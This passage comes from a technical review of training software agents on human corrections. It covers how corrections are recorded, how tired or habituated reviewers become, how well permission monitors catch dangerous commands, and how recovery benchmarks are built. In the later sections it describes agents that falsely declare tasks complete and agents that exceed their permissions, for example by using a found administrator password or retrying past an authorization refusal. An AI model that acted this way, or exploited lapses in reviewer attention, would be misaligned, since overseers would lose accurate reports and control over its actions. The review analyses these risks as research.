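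Guo and colleagues then built a prediction model into the web agent, so that it asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than participants in the first study had rated the original. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the original, and no comparison group used it at the same time. The ratings measure how pleasant and useful the agent was to work with, not whether it asks at the moments when a correction would teach it most.

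### Errors and preferences

When a user takes over, the developer needs to know whether the agent made an error or the user had a different preference. An action is an error if a competent person with the same instructions and history would have rejected it. The user's correction reflects a preference if it concerns something the instructions left open.

Two examples from Guo and colleagues show the difference, although they list both under preferences. One user asked for shoes under $100, and the agent made an error by ignoring the limit it had been given. Another asked for toothpaste and thought about the brand only after seeing the agent choose one. The agent could not have known which brand this user wanted, and another customer might have been happy with its choice.

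Training on the second correction unchanged would teach the agent to pick one person's preferred brand when the history never mentions it. As in the example of the kettle on the stove, the expert knows something the agent doesn't, and here the expert is the user. The developer can add the user's wish to the history and train the agent to follow it, or use the case to teach the agent when to ask.

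An agent may also be able to follow a user's preference without being trained on it. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a system that turns users' corrections into written rules for a coding agent. The system checks whether a rule should last beyond the current task and whether it applies everywhere or only to one project. It then loads the relevant rules for later tasks, without changing the agent's parameters. For example, a user can have tabs instead of spaces in one codebase without affecting anyone else's agent.

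The wording of a complaint does not always show whether the agent made an error. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, separates corrections, rejections and failure reports. In one session the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked, which is evidence of an error. In another the user undid the agent's finished work and asked for a completely different approach. The work may have been bad, or the user may have changed their mind. Systems such as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which train an agent directly on users' replies during ordinary use, face this ambiguity continuously, while a separate annotation step at least allows someone to ask what the complaint meant.

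### What each correction should record

Suppose that a person had been watching the database run from earlier, in which the agent searched for addresses containing "test" and was about to delete all 212 matches. The tool holds the deletion for approval, and the person replaces it. A useful record would look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| State | The task, turns 1 to 4 with their results, a snapshot of the database and the model version |
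| Rejected action | Delete all 212 accounts (not carried out) |
| Replacement | List the 212 accounts with the date of each one's last order |
| Reason | "I searched for 'test' anywhere in the address, so some matches may be customers. I should check the list first." |
| Type | Error |
| Immediate result | 212 accounts listed, 9 of them with orders |
| Final outcome | 203 test accounts deleted, all customers kept |
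| Source | Written by a person, checked by a second |

The snapshot lets the developer return to this state later, for example to see how often a newer model still proposes the deletion. Xiaomi's records instead contain a screenshot and the history of actions, which are enough for training but not for restarting the task from that state. They also include the position and type of the error, the original and corrected actions, the annotator's reason and the result of a quality check.

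Annotators should write the reason when they make the correction. ByteDance tried adding reasoning to recorded actions afterward and found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking, so it had annotators think aloud while recording its demonstrations. The first-person wording follows *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), in which a model reviews an agent's steps and writes each reason as if the agent were reflecting on its own mistake. The student can then learn the reason as part of its own reasoning. The reason should mention only what the agent could have known, which rules out "Ms. Ortiz is one of our oldest customers."

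The source field becomes important once models help with the labeling. In *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), a tool for labeling finished runs, a model can suggest answers. The tool marks every answer as human or machine, and suggestions never overwrite a person's decision.

This record yields two kinds of training example. For supervised fine-tuning, the student reads the state and learns to produce the reason and the replacement. The rejected action also allows preference training, which ByteDance used for the first UI-TARS. If a⁺ is the replacement, a⁻ the rejected action and s the state, the loss is

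L = −log σ( β · log [π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)] − β · log [π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)] )

where π is the student, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the student may move from the copy. The loss falls as the student raises the probability of the replacement relative to that of the rejected action.

The comparison holds only for the stored state. Two turns later, once the agent has removed the nine customers from the list, deleting is the correct action. Without the history in the record, the student might learn never to delete anything.

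## Human labor and fatigue

People who correct an agent spend much of their time on turns that need no correction. They also read the history, find their place again after interruptions, and write the better action, which a second person often checks. Most tools reduce only part of this work, so it helps to measure how many hours each part takes before choosing one.

### An estimate in hours

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each turn needs 167 hours to read 1,000 runs of 30 turns each. If three turns per run need a correction and each correction takes another 60 seconds to write, that adds 50 hours, for a total of 217.

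Alternatively, a program can flag three suspicious turns per run and show the person only those. At 80 seconds each (20 to read and 60 to write), they take 67 hours. This excludes the time spent reading earlier turns. If the flags are placed at random, the last one comes around turn 23, with about 20 unflagged turns before it. Skimming those at five seconds each adds 28 hours, for a total of about 94. Flagging saves time only if each flagged turn takes less than 260 seconds, including the time spent on earlier turns.

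At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the full review costs about $10,800 and the flagged review about $4,700. Real wages depend heavily on the skill required, so the hours are the more useful figure. Having a second person reread one run in ten in full adds 17 hours to either version.

Having the expert review only the steps a program flags takes less work, but it also misses every mistake the program doesn't flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives figures for one such program, which blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked the flags, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Over 30,000 turns, the first filter alone would raise about 2,550 false alarms, and the two stages together about 120. At 20 seconds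 each, dismissing them would take about 14 hours with the first filter alone and 40 minutes with both stages. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases. The program also looks only for dangerous actions, so it would not flag an agent that kept searching the wrong file.

### When the person decides to step in

Robotics researchers had already looked for ways to save a supervisor's time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people make poor labelers in ordinary DAgger. When the student is steering the car, a driver who turns the wheel gets no feedback and may start to overcorrect.

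In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the student drives the car until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. The method adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars in the way. In simulation, its student learned faster and more steadily than students trained with DAgger or behavior cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the behavior-cloning student left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger student left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger student stayed on the road and had no collisions. The researchers caution that the road test was too small to support firm conclusions. They also didn't measure the workload of the driver, who still has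 to watch all the time.

A person's interventions can also help a program learn when to call for help. The student consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much their outputs differed whenever the person stepped in. They used the average difference over the last quarter of the interventions as a threshold. In simulation, students that started above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per meter as those that started below it.

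### When the robot asks for help

A robot that asks for help frees the person to do other work, but each request interrupts that work. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the supervisor's burden as

B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches between robot and person in either direction, D is the number of actions the person takes, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Taking over ten times for two actions each costs 20L + 20. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

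LazyDAgger modifies an earlier method, SafeDAgger, in which the robot calls the person when it predicts that their actions would differ by more than a set threshold. SafeDAgger returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference drops below that threshold, so control can flip back and forth. To avoid constant switching, LazyDAgger leaves the person in control until their actual action differs from the robot's proposed action by less than a second, lower threshold. During training, it also adds random noise to the person's actions so that the robot encounters more of the surrounding states.

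In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, but the supervisor was another program. A person supervised the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth and fold a cloth. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with LazyDAgger and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger needed fewer switches in total (21 instead of 53) but more actions from the person (43 instead of 34).

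Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the supervisor set a budget α, the share of steps on which the robot may ask for help. The robot asks if

novelty(s) > δ or risk(s) > β

Novelty is the disagreement between several copies of the student. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state. With α = 0.01, the thresholds δ and β are each set so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed them. The person keeps control until the person and the robot agree closely on the next action and the risk has fallen below its median.

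The researchers first trained a simulated robot to thread a ring over a peg. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three such robots. They played a memory card game between requests, except with HG-DAgger, when they watched the robots the whole time.

| Method | Success of the trained robot alone | Human actions per training run | Takeovers, three robots | Tasks completed, three robots | Card pairs found |
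|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 20.3 | 10.6 | 5.1 | |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 19.8 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 13.2 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 43.6 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's lead in the first column is hard to interpret, because its robot got more than twice as many human actions per run as any other. The study with three robots is better evidence that ThriftyDAgger saves labor, since people took over less often, took fewer actions and still completed more tasks. Removing either novelty or risk from the rule lowered the trained robot's success to 49%.

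Participants also rated their mental load and frustration lower with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two. These ratings, like the workload scores in the onPanda study, measure how demanding the work felt. They don't show whether people's decisions got worse as they went on.

### When the supervisor has to read

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognize danger and react. A driver can see a parked car ahead, but someone reviewing an agent's command to delete 212 accounts can judge it only by going back to see how the agent chose them.

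The time per switch, L, is no longer constant either. As with a model expert, reading the history for the first time takes up much of the time, and more of it the later the person joins. Several short takeovers in the same run may therefore take little more time than one long one, unless the person has handled other runs in between and forgotten the history of this one.

LazyDAgger measures disagreement as the distance between two movements, which has no simple equivalent for text. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a more recent robotics method, blends the person's action with the robot's. It is of little use for an agent that works in text, because there is no sensible average of two shell commands.

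Novelty is a weak signal too, since almost no long history repeats an earlier one word for word. Risk is more promising for a developer who has a verifier and many finished runs to estimate the chance of success from. ThriftyDAgger's method of setting thresholds would then carry over easily. Sending the riskiest 10% of turns to a person gives the three turns per run in the estimate above. But the budget controls only how often the program asks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the benefit depends on how accurate the underlying estimates are.

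LazyDAgger assumes that the task can pause while the person gets ready. This is easier for software agents than for robots, because an agent repairing code can usually wait until the next morning.

### Evidence of declining attention

No published study appears to have measured fatigue among people who correct language agents over long sessions. The nearest evidence comes from people approving an agent's commands and from people labeling text.

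Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Tiredness may not be the cause of this large decline in performance, since seeing fifty harmless prompts also teaches a person to expect the next one to be harmless. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click fastest may be the most likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have lowered the rate throughout. Anthropic used the result to support replacing most prompts with its own program, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

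*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) also reports signs of fatigue in people who had labeled conversations for an hour. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students over a longer period in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. The students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

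Fatigue is only one explanation for this result. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the time between the students' labels for the same tweet grew. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. Working speed had no clear relation to agreement, so a developer cannot rely on it to spot careless labels.

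*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect of reviewer fatigue on an approval system. If each request tires the reviewer a little, a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe than one that asks less often. The result involves no human participants, so it gives no evidence of how quickly real reviewers tire.

### Approval habits and justified trust

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in figures from March 2026 and 97% in figures from August. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer is known.

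Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People may read more carefully when the content is worth reading, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with as a matter of taste.

Some user habits seem to be a reaction to the number and quality of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, and some of those users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files.

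Experienced users also use automatic approval more and interrupt more, according to an Anthropic analysis covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of steps. People who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less, so this pattern fits a change from approving each step to monitoring for problems. But the pattern may partly reflect who kept using the tool, since people who had bad experiences may have quit before their 750th session.

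*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of shift in code review by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

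Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so the data fit either explanation.

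People can also defer to an agent when they are neither tired nor in the habit of approving. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, even though the researchers had picked that option at random. An annotation tool that shows the agent's proposal first, as ByteDance's does, may therefore collect many acceptances from people who would have chosen something else if they hadn't seen the proposal.

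### Correction time as the model improves

There is some evidence that corrections get faster as the model learns from them. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, had people correct a model's labels for the elements of flowcharts and phone screenshots, and retrained the model after every five images. On screenshots, the share of the model's labels that people accepted unchanged rose from zero to 77% over 20 rounds, and on flowcharts it reached nearly 100%. The median time per image fell substantially for both. The study had no comparison with a model that wasn't retrained, so people may have become faster partly through practice.

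These were single images, where a wrong label is visible on the screen. Reviewing an agent's run is mostly reading, and a better agent does not make its history easier to read. If 10% of turns contain an error, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each turn finds one every 3.3 minutes on average. If the agent improves until only 1% do, finding one takes about 33 minutes. The reviewer writes less per run, but each correction takes more time, which makes flagging more attractive as training goes on.

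### Checks on the corrections

Planting errors is the most direct way to test annotators' attention. The developer replaces the displayed text of some actions with known mistakes, at random points early and late in a session, and counts how many the annotators catch. As in Anthropic's experiment, the planted actions never need to run, and they have to stay out of the training data. If annotators catch 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80% with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the developer will need to pool many sessions to detect a decline within a session. The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones, because an annotator who spots every attempt to wipe a disk may still overlook a search that is slightly too broad.

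Showing an annotator the same item twice tests their consistency. The annotator corrects a turn in the first half hour, then sees it again near the end of the day or a week later. Because the item is the same, a worse second correction cannot be due to harder material. Several next actions may be acceptable, so the two corrections need not match word for word. Someone who doesn't know which came first should judge whether each is acceptable. Annotators may remember striking cases, which would weaken the test. None of the studies above tried this method.

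In *BanglaMemeX* (2026), annotators labeled memes in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, up to a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day. The limit came from a trial in which annotators reported becoming less attentive beyond it. This fits the signs of fatigue that another project found after an hour of labeling conversations, but neither project tested whether shorter sessions produce better labels. Sessions could reasonably start at 45 minutes and then be adjusted according to the share of planted errors that experts catch. A break should not split an agent run if the expert would have to reread its history afterward.

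A second reviewer can save effort by concentrating on doubtful items. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to find bad labels, using good labels they had corrupted by moving boxes or swapping categories. On screenshots, checking the 10% of labels the program ranked as most suspicious turned up 2.35 times as many errors as checking a random 10%. On flowcharts, it turned up 2.89 times as many. However, a second reviewer who checks only that 10% finds only about 24% to 29% of all errors.

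Some second reviews should therefore cover complete runs chosen at random. Reviewing fifty runs of 30 turns takes about eight hours at 20 seconds a turn, and lets the developer estimate what the flagging misses. Because the analysts followed the agent's preference so readily, the second reviewer should record a judgment before seeing the first reviewer's. Yu and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, rotating reviewers and auditing long streaks of approvals. Both take little effort, but a long streak may only mean that the agent was doing well.

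## Testing on failures absent from training

Corrections cover only the mistakes the agent made while an expert was available. It will make other mistakes in use, so its developer needs to know whether it learned to recover from errors in general or only to repair the ones it trained on. Most published tests don't show which, because they change the tasks but not the kinds of error.

### Four kinds of test

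The example in the table is an agent that repairs software. The *harness* is the program that runs the agent's tools and assembles its history.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A different bug, with the same tools and the same opportunities for error |
| Environment | A codebase with an unfamiliar layout, or a test server that sometimes fails |
| Kind of error | Corrections covered searches in the wrong file, but now the agent has believed a false report that its edit was saved |
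| Tools or harness | The file viewer has different commands, or the harness deletes old reasoning from the history |

A benchmark can introduce new tasks, new kinds of mistakes, and new tools at the same time. If the score then drops, the developer doesn't know whether the student needs more varied tasks, corrections of other mistakes, or practice with the new tools.

### Task success and recovery

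Let e be the share of runs in which the agent makes an error, and r the share of those runs that still end in success. If runs without an error always succeed, then

success = (1 − e) + e · r

A higher score on new tasks can come from a lower e, a higher r or both. Here are two agents with the same score over 100 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without an error | 50 | 20 |
| Runs with an error | 50 | 80 |
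| Successful runs despite an error | 10 | 40 |
| All successful runs | 60 | 60 |
| Recovery rate, r | 20% | 50% |

Suppose both agents move to an unfamiliar environment where 90 of 100 runs contain an error, and their recovery rates stay the same. Agent A now completes 28 tasks and agent B completes 55.

Training can raise an agent's success rate without measurably improving its ability to recover from mistakes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates a desktop computer extra training on successful runs. Its success rate on 184 long tasks rose from 9.2% to 13.8%. They also restarted the agent from 571 states that its original version had reached after a mistake. It recovered from two of them (0.35%) both before and after the extra training. When they trained it on the same amount of text from successful recoveries,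 its success rate rose to 24.5%, and it recovered from 59 of the 571 states. An agent this weak seldom finishes such tasks even from a clean start, so the test may have missed a small improvement in recovery from training on successful runs.

*ReflectPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. After ordinary training, an 8-billion-parameter model made fewer errors but recovered from them about as often as before.

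In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They made a customer-service agent's tools fail at random, for example by timing out or returning outdated data, and used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to handle these failures. On 402 new tasks, the model's success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4% with failing tools but stayed at about 64% with working tools, so testing only with working tools would have missed the improvement.

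### New rooms and new software issues

The closest evidence on short takeovers comes from the 128-task ALFWorld experiment in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*. The corrections raised success by 12.9 points (from 69.8% to 82.7%) in room layouts that also appeared in training. In layouts that did not, the gain was less than half as large, at 5.7 points (from 71.5% to 77.2%).

The student had done slightly better in the unfamiliar rooms before the corrections, so those rooms were not inherently harder. The student may have learned where objects usually are in the training rooms along with how to recover, as the student in LEAP did. Chance could also explain much of the gap between the two gains, since 7.2 points is about ten of the 134 games in unfamiliar rooms.

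The unfamiliar rooms change the layout but not the types of errors. The student uses the same commands for the same kinds of household tasks, and it can still search the wrong drawer or fail to heat the mug. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the student can recover from a kind of mistake that the expert never corrected.

The software experiments by Li and colleagues mainly test new tasks. They trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues, and tested on 100 other SWE-Gym issues and on SWE-bench Verified. On the SWE-Gym issues, turn mixing solved one more than on-policy distillation with the smaller student and three more with the larger one. On SWE-bench Verified, it led by just under four points with each student, so there is no sign that the advantage shrinks on a new collection. But both tests used the same tools and harness as training and measured only how many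 issues the agent solved.

### Starting from the same damaged states

Measuring recovery in each agent's own runs can make an agent that avoids easy mistakes look worse at recovering, because only the hard ones are left. Hu and colleagues restarted several leading models, each from its own failed states. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its failed states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%, even though GPT 5.5 completed far more tasks from a clean start (85.0% against 68.9%). Hu and colleagues point out that GPT 5.5's remaining failures were harder.

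A fairer comparison gives every agent the same failures to repair. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built such a test, GUI-RobustEval, from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. They prepared each case in three steps:

1. Human experts found the action that caused the failure and assigned it to one of 11 error types.
2. They repaired any unrelated mistakes that came before it.
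3. The test system replayed the run up to a point at most five steps after the harmful action.

The agent being tested takes over from there, with the earlier steps in its history. The 1,216 cases test whether the agent notices the error immediately and whether it completes the task.

Noticing an error does not guarantee that an agent can repair it. GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% of the errors, and a system that paired it with a second model for locating items on the screen noticed 34.6%. Yet when each took over a task five steps after the error, GPT 5.1 alone completed 11.2% of the tasks and the pair completed 29.1%. A low recovery score can therefore reflect trouble clicking the right button as well as trouble recovering.

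Most agents also did worse when more steps had passed since the error. The results at a depth of zero steps are hard to interpret because the paper describes that setting both as starting just after the error and as starting from a history without one.

Bu and colleagues also created training data called RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), using 20,000 tasks that are not in the test. An agent attempts each task four times. Over 32 further rounds, the system starts new attempts from points in successful runs where the agent is likely to go wrong, and from errors in failed runs. For the failed runs, it gives the agent advice based on other attempts at the same task. The student trains only on the steps that automatic judges consider correct, with the earlier steps as context.

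The most informative experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps from different sources. In the last three rows of the table, 10,000 of those steps are *reflections*, in which the agent recognizes a mistake and responds to it. The human reflections concern mistakes people made while recording demonstrations, and the RoTS reflections concern mistakes agents made.

| Training data | Errors noticed | Success after an error | Ordinary OSWorld success |
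|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human demonstrations and human reflections | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human demonstrations and RoTS reflections | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| RoTS steps and RoTS reflections | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing the human reflections with RoTS ones changed only a tenth of the data but raised success after an error by eight points, while ordinary success rose by less than three. The mistakes came from agents other than the student, so corrections of other agents' errors can evidently help too. But when reflections made up 30% of the data, ordinary success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflections.

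This is good evidence that practice on agents' mistakes improves recovery on new tasks. It does not show that agents can recover from new kinds of error, because Bu and colleagues designed RoTS to match the mistakes agents commonly make, and the test samples those same mistakes.

Hu and colleagues' training data has the same limitation. It came from different tasks than the test, but from failures by the same six agents. Their student's recovery rate fell from 16.2% just after the error to 5.0% fifteen steps later, and to zero at twenty. The data collection covered delays of up to 25 steps, so the student had already seen delays this long. A more likely cause is that the agent could see only its 20 latest screenshots, which no longer included the one showing the mistake. A developer would have to change the agent's memory to fix that.

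To find out what was stopping the agents from recovering, Hu and colleagues ran them from each of 2,250 damaged states three times. The agents recovered from 102 states without help, 145 when told that there had been an error, and 226 when also told where it was. Locating the error was thus a larger obstacle than realizing there was one. But about 90% of the runs failed even when the agents were told the location, so most of the difficulty lay in repairing the damage and finishing the task.

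### Recovery-Bench

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a benchmark in which one agent takes over a task after another has failed. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, first attempts command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. When it fails, a stronger model receives the files from the failed attempt and, in some versions, its history.

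Five models solved an average of 26.3% of the original tasks, but only 11.2% of the recovery tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the original tasks, with 34.8%, but third on the recovery tasks. GPT-5 ranked first on the recovery tasks, despite solving only 20.2% of the original ones. The damaged files alone lowered scores, adding a summary of the failed attempt lowered them further, and adding the full history lowered them most.

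Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the recovery set contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed. Letta could have checked this by scoring all the models on those tasks from a clean start. The change in ranking is more convincing evidence than the drop that recovery is a separate skill, though the post gives no margins of error.

The most recent results are weak evidence of the models' ability. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 of the failed states. The models could retry, verify the earlier work or hand over to a new agent, and each option ran eight times for each model and state, for 864 runs. Success rates were between 1.4% and 8.3%, but only 364 runs produced a result for the verifier to check. In 487 runs the model failed to follow the test's required protocol, and 13 were invalid for technical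 reasons.

Xu and colleagues used these runs to show that a consistent ranking of recovery options doesn't mean any of them works. For one model, repeated trials agreed 85.4% of the time on which option was best, but only because every option had failed and tied at zero. Even a clear winner can be a poor choice. Two options that succeed 20% and 10% of the time have the same order and gap as two that succeed 90% and 80% of the time. A recovery test should therefore report success rates as well as the winner.

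### Disrupted websites

An agent also needs to recover when its environment malfunctions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on seven websites. Each agent does every task twice, once on the normal site and once after a controlled change, such as a temporary server error, a hidden button or a false message that a change was saved. The instruction and the required result stay the same, and a competent user can work around every change.

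The six agents that read web pages as text had pass rates 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points lower on the disrupted sites. People's pass rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and by 5.7 points when they immediately repeated the same task. The agents' drops were 1.8 to 2.8 times as large as people's first-attempt drop, and three to five times as large as their repeat-attempt drop. The first attempts make a fairer comparison because the agents kept no memory between runs. People did only 140 of the tasks, so their drops amount to 14 and 8 tasks.

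In 75% of the agents' failures on disrupted sites, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The agents did especially badly when the page showed a success message but the server had not stored the change, failing 70% of these runs. Reloading the page and checking the result would have revealed the problem. Training with corrections could teach agents to do this, but only if the expert checks the result in its own turns.

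BreakingWeb also shows that the harness can change how often a model fails and in what way. Yin and colleagues ran three of the same models in a harness that provides only screenshots. Even on normal sites, the models' pass rates were 21 to 51 points lower than with text. On disrupted sites, most of their failures were also of a different kind, such as repeating an action without making progress. A developer who collects corrections in one harness may therefore get few examples of the mistakes the same model would make in another.

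None of these agents had trained on corrections for the test, and the results measure the room for improvement. A developer could run the same paired tasks before and after training to see whether corrections help.

### Errors and tools left out of training

Only one of these training studies excludes a whole category of errors from training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on tool calls made harder in 16 ways, such as by adding typing errors to the request or a second tool with the same name. They left out six kinds of runtime error, including timeouts, server errors and refused authorization. These errors lowered the accuracy of an otherwise identical model, and the trained model recovered about 27% of that loss. Without any errors, the two models were about equally accurate, at 64.3% for the trained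 model and 63.8% for the other.

This is some evidence of transfer to new kinds of error, but the test is narrow. Each task needs one correct tool call. The harness intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message, and the model gets full credit if it then makes the right call. A model that always repeats its correct call would score perfectly. Zhou and colleagues think their training made the model more persistent.

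*Agent-Diff* (2026) tested nine models on longer tasks in business software and found that repeating the same call predicted a lower score for eight of them. Looking up the correct value predicted a higher score. The errors that Zhou and colleagues used also came from the tools, and the study involved no expert corrections, so it doesn't show whether correcting one kind of student mistake helps with another.

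Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how recovery training transfers to new tools. They trained a model on retail customer-service tasks. Without further training, its success rate when tools failed rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general function-calling benchmark, compared with 6.3 points on new retail tasks. The change on telephone-service tasks was within the noise. These small gains come from a single training run, and the tests used the same types of tool failure as training.

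Some of the benefit does not require training. Chen and colleagues gave the original model notes on which tools could replace one another and how often each kind of failure had been recoverable. Its success rate on the new retail tasks with failing tools rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, a larger gain than training alone produced. However, the system updated the notes after every test task using the task's result, which an agent in ordinary use would not always know.

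Notes and examples seem to transfer best when the failure is familiar. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026), a recovery rule developed for one kind of financial task scored 89.5% on another kind with the same type of failure. A rule tuned to the second task scored 90.0%. *PALADIN* (2025) chooses a recovery by comparing each new failure with more than 55 stored examples, which cover seven known error types. Such a system will always find a closest example, even for an error that resembles none of them.

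Evidence is mixed on whether lessons from an agent's own failures help with new ones. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that lessons from other task categories fixed three of an agent's six failures in a new category, but six cases are too few to estimate a rate. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) attributes the difficulty of generalizing partly to wrong diagnoses, in which the agent credits an action that contributed to the failure.

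### Improper actions

An agent can also complete a task by doing something it was not allowed to do, such as using an administrator's password it found in a file or changing records the request did not cover. There appears to be no published test of whether correcting one such action makes an agent less likely to take a different one in a new situation.

The nearest studies do not test whether corrections help agents with failures absent from training. ReflectPO grouped an agent's errors into five categories, including one for unverified identity and authorization, and reports better recovery across several of them. It derived the categories from the errors themselves and held none out of training. BreakingWeb marks an agent as failing if it alters protected data, but its agents received no corrections for doing so.

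Tests of recovery can reward the wrong behavior. Zhou and colleagues include a refusal for lack of authorization among their runtime errors, and the model earns full credit by making the right call again. That is sensible in their test, where the refusal is a temporary fault. In a real company, the same refusal may mean that the agent has reached the limit of its permissions and should stop. Training that makes an agent more persistent could therefore improve its recovery score while making it more likely to exceed those limits.

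### A test with held-out errors

None of these studies combines held-out error types, shared starting states and equal spending on experts. Hu and colleagues came close, but they matched the amount of training text, not what it cost to produce. A test that combines all three could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred failed runs, and have people sort the decisive mistakes by what the agent got wrong. Types might include searching in the wrong place, trusting a false report of success and exceeding permissions. Sorting by error message would make the test too easy, because a student that retries after a timeout will probably also retry after a server error.
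2. Choose one type to hold out. Remove every run that contains it from the training data, including complete expert runs. Masking the mistake is not enough, because it stays in the history and the expert's next action shows the student how to respond.
3. Prepare three training sets with the same expert cost, counting discarded takeovers. One adds complete expert runs, one adds corrections without the held-out type, and one adds corrections of every type. Train several students on each set, all starting from the same initial model.
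4. Build damaged states from new tasks, using failures by several agents. Repair unrelated earlier mistakes, and keep a state only if a person or a strong model can still finish the task from there. Make a second copy of each state without the decisive mistake.
5. Start every student from both copies, with the same history format, tools and number of turns left. The undamaged copy shows whether the student could have finished the task anyway.
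6. Give no hint that anything is wrong. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), computer-use agents did about 18 points better on average when they received an explicit request to recover.
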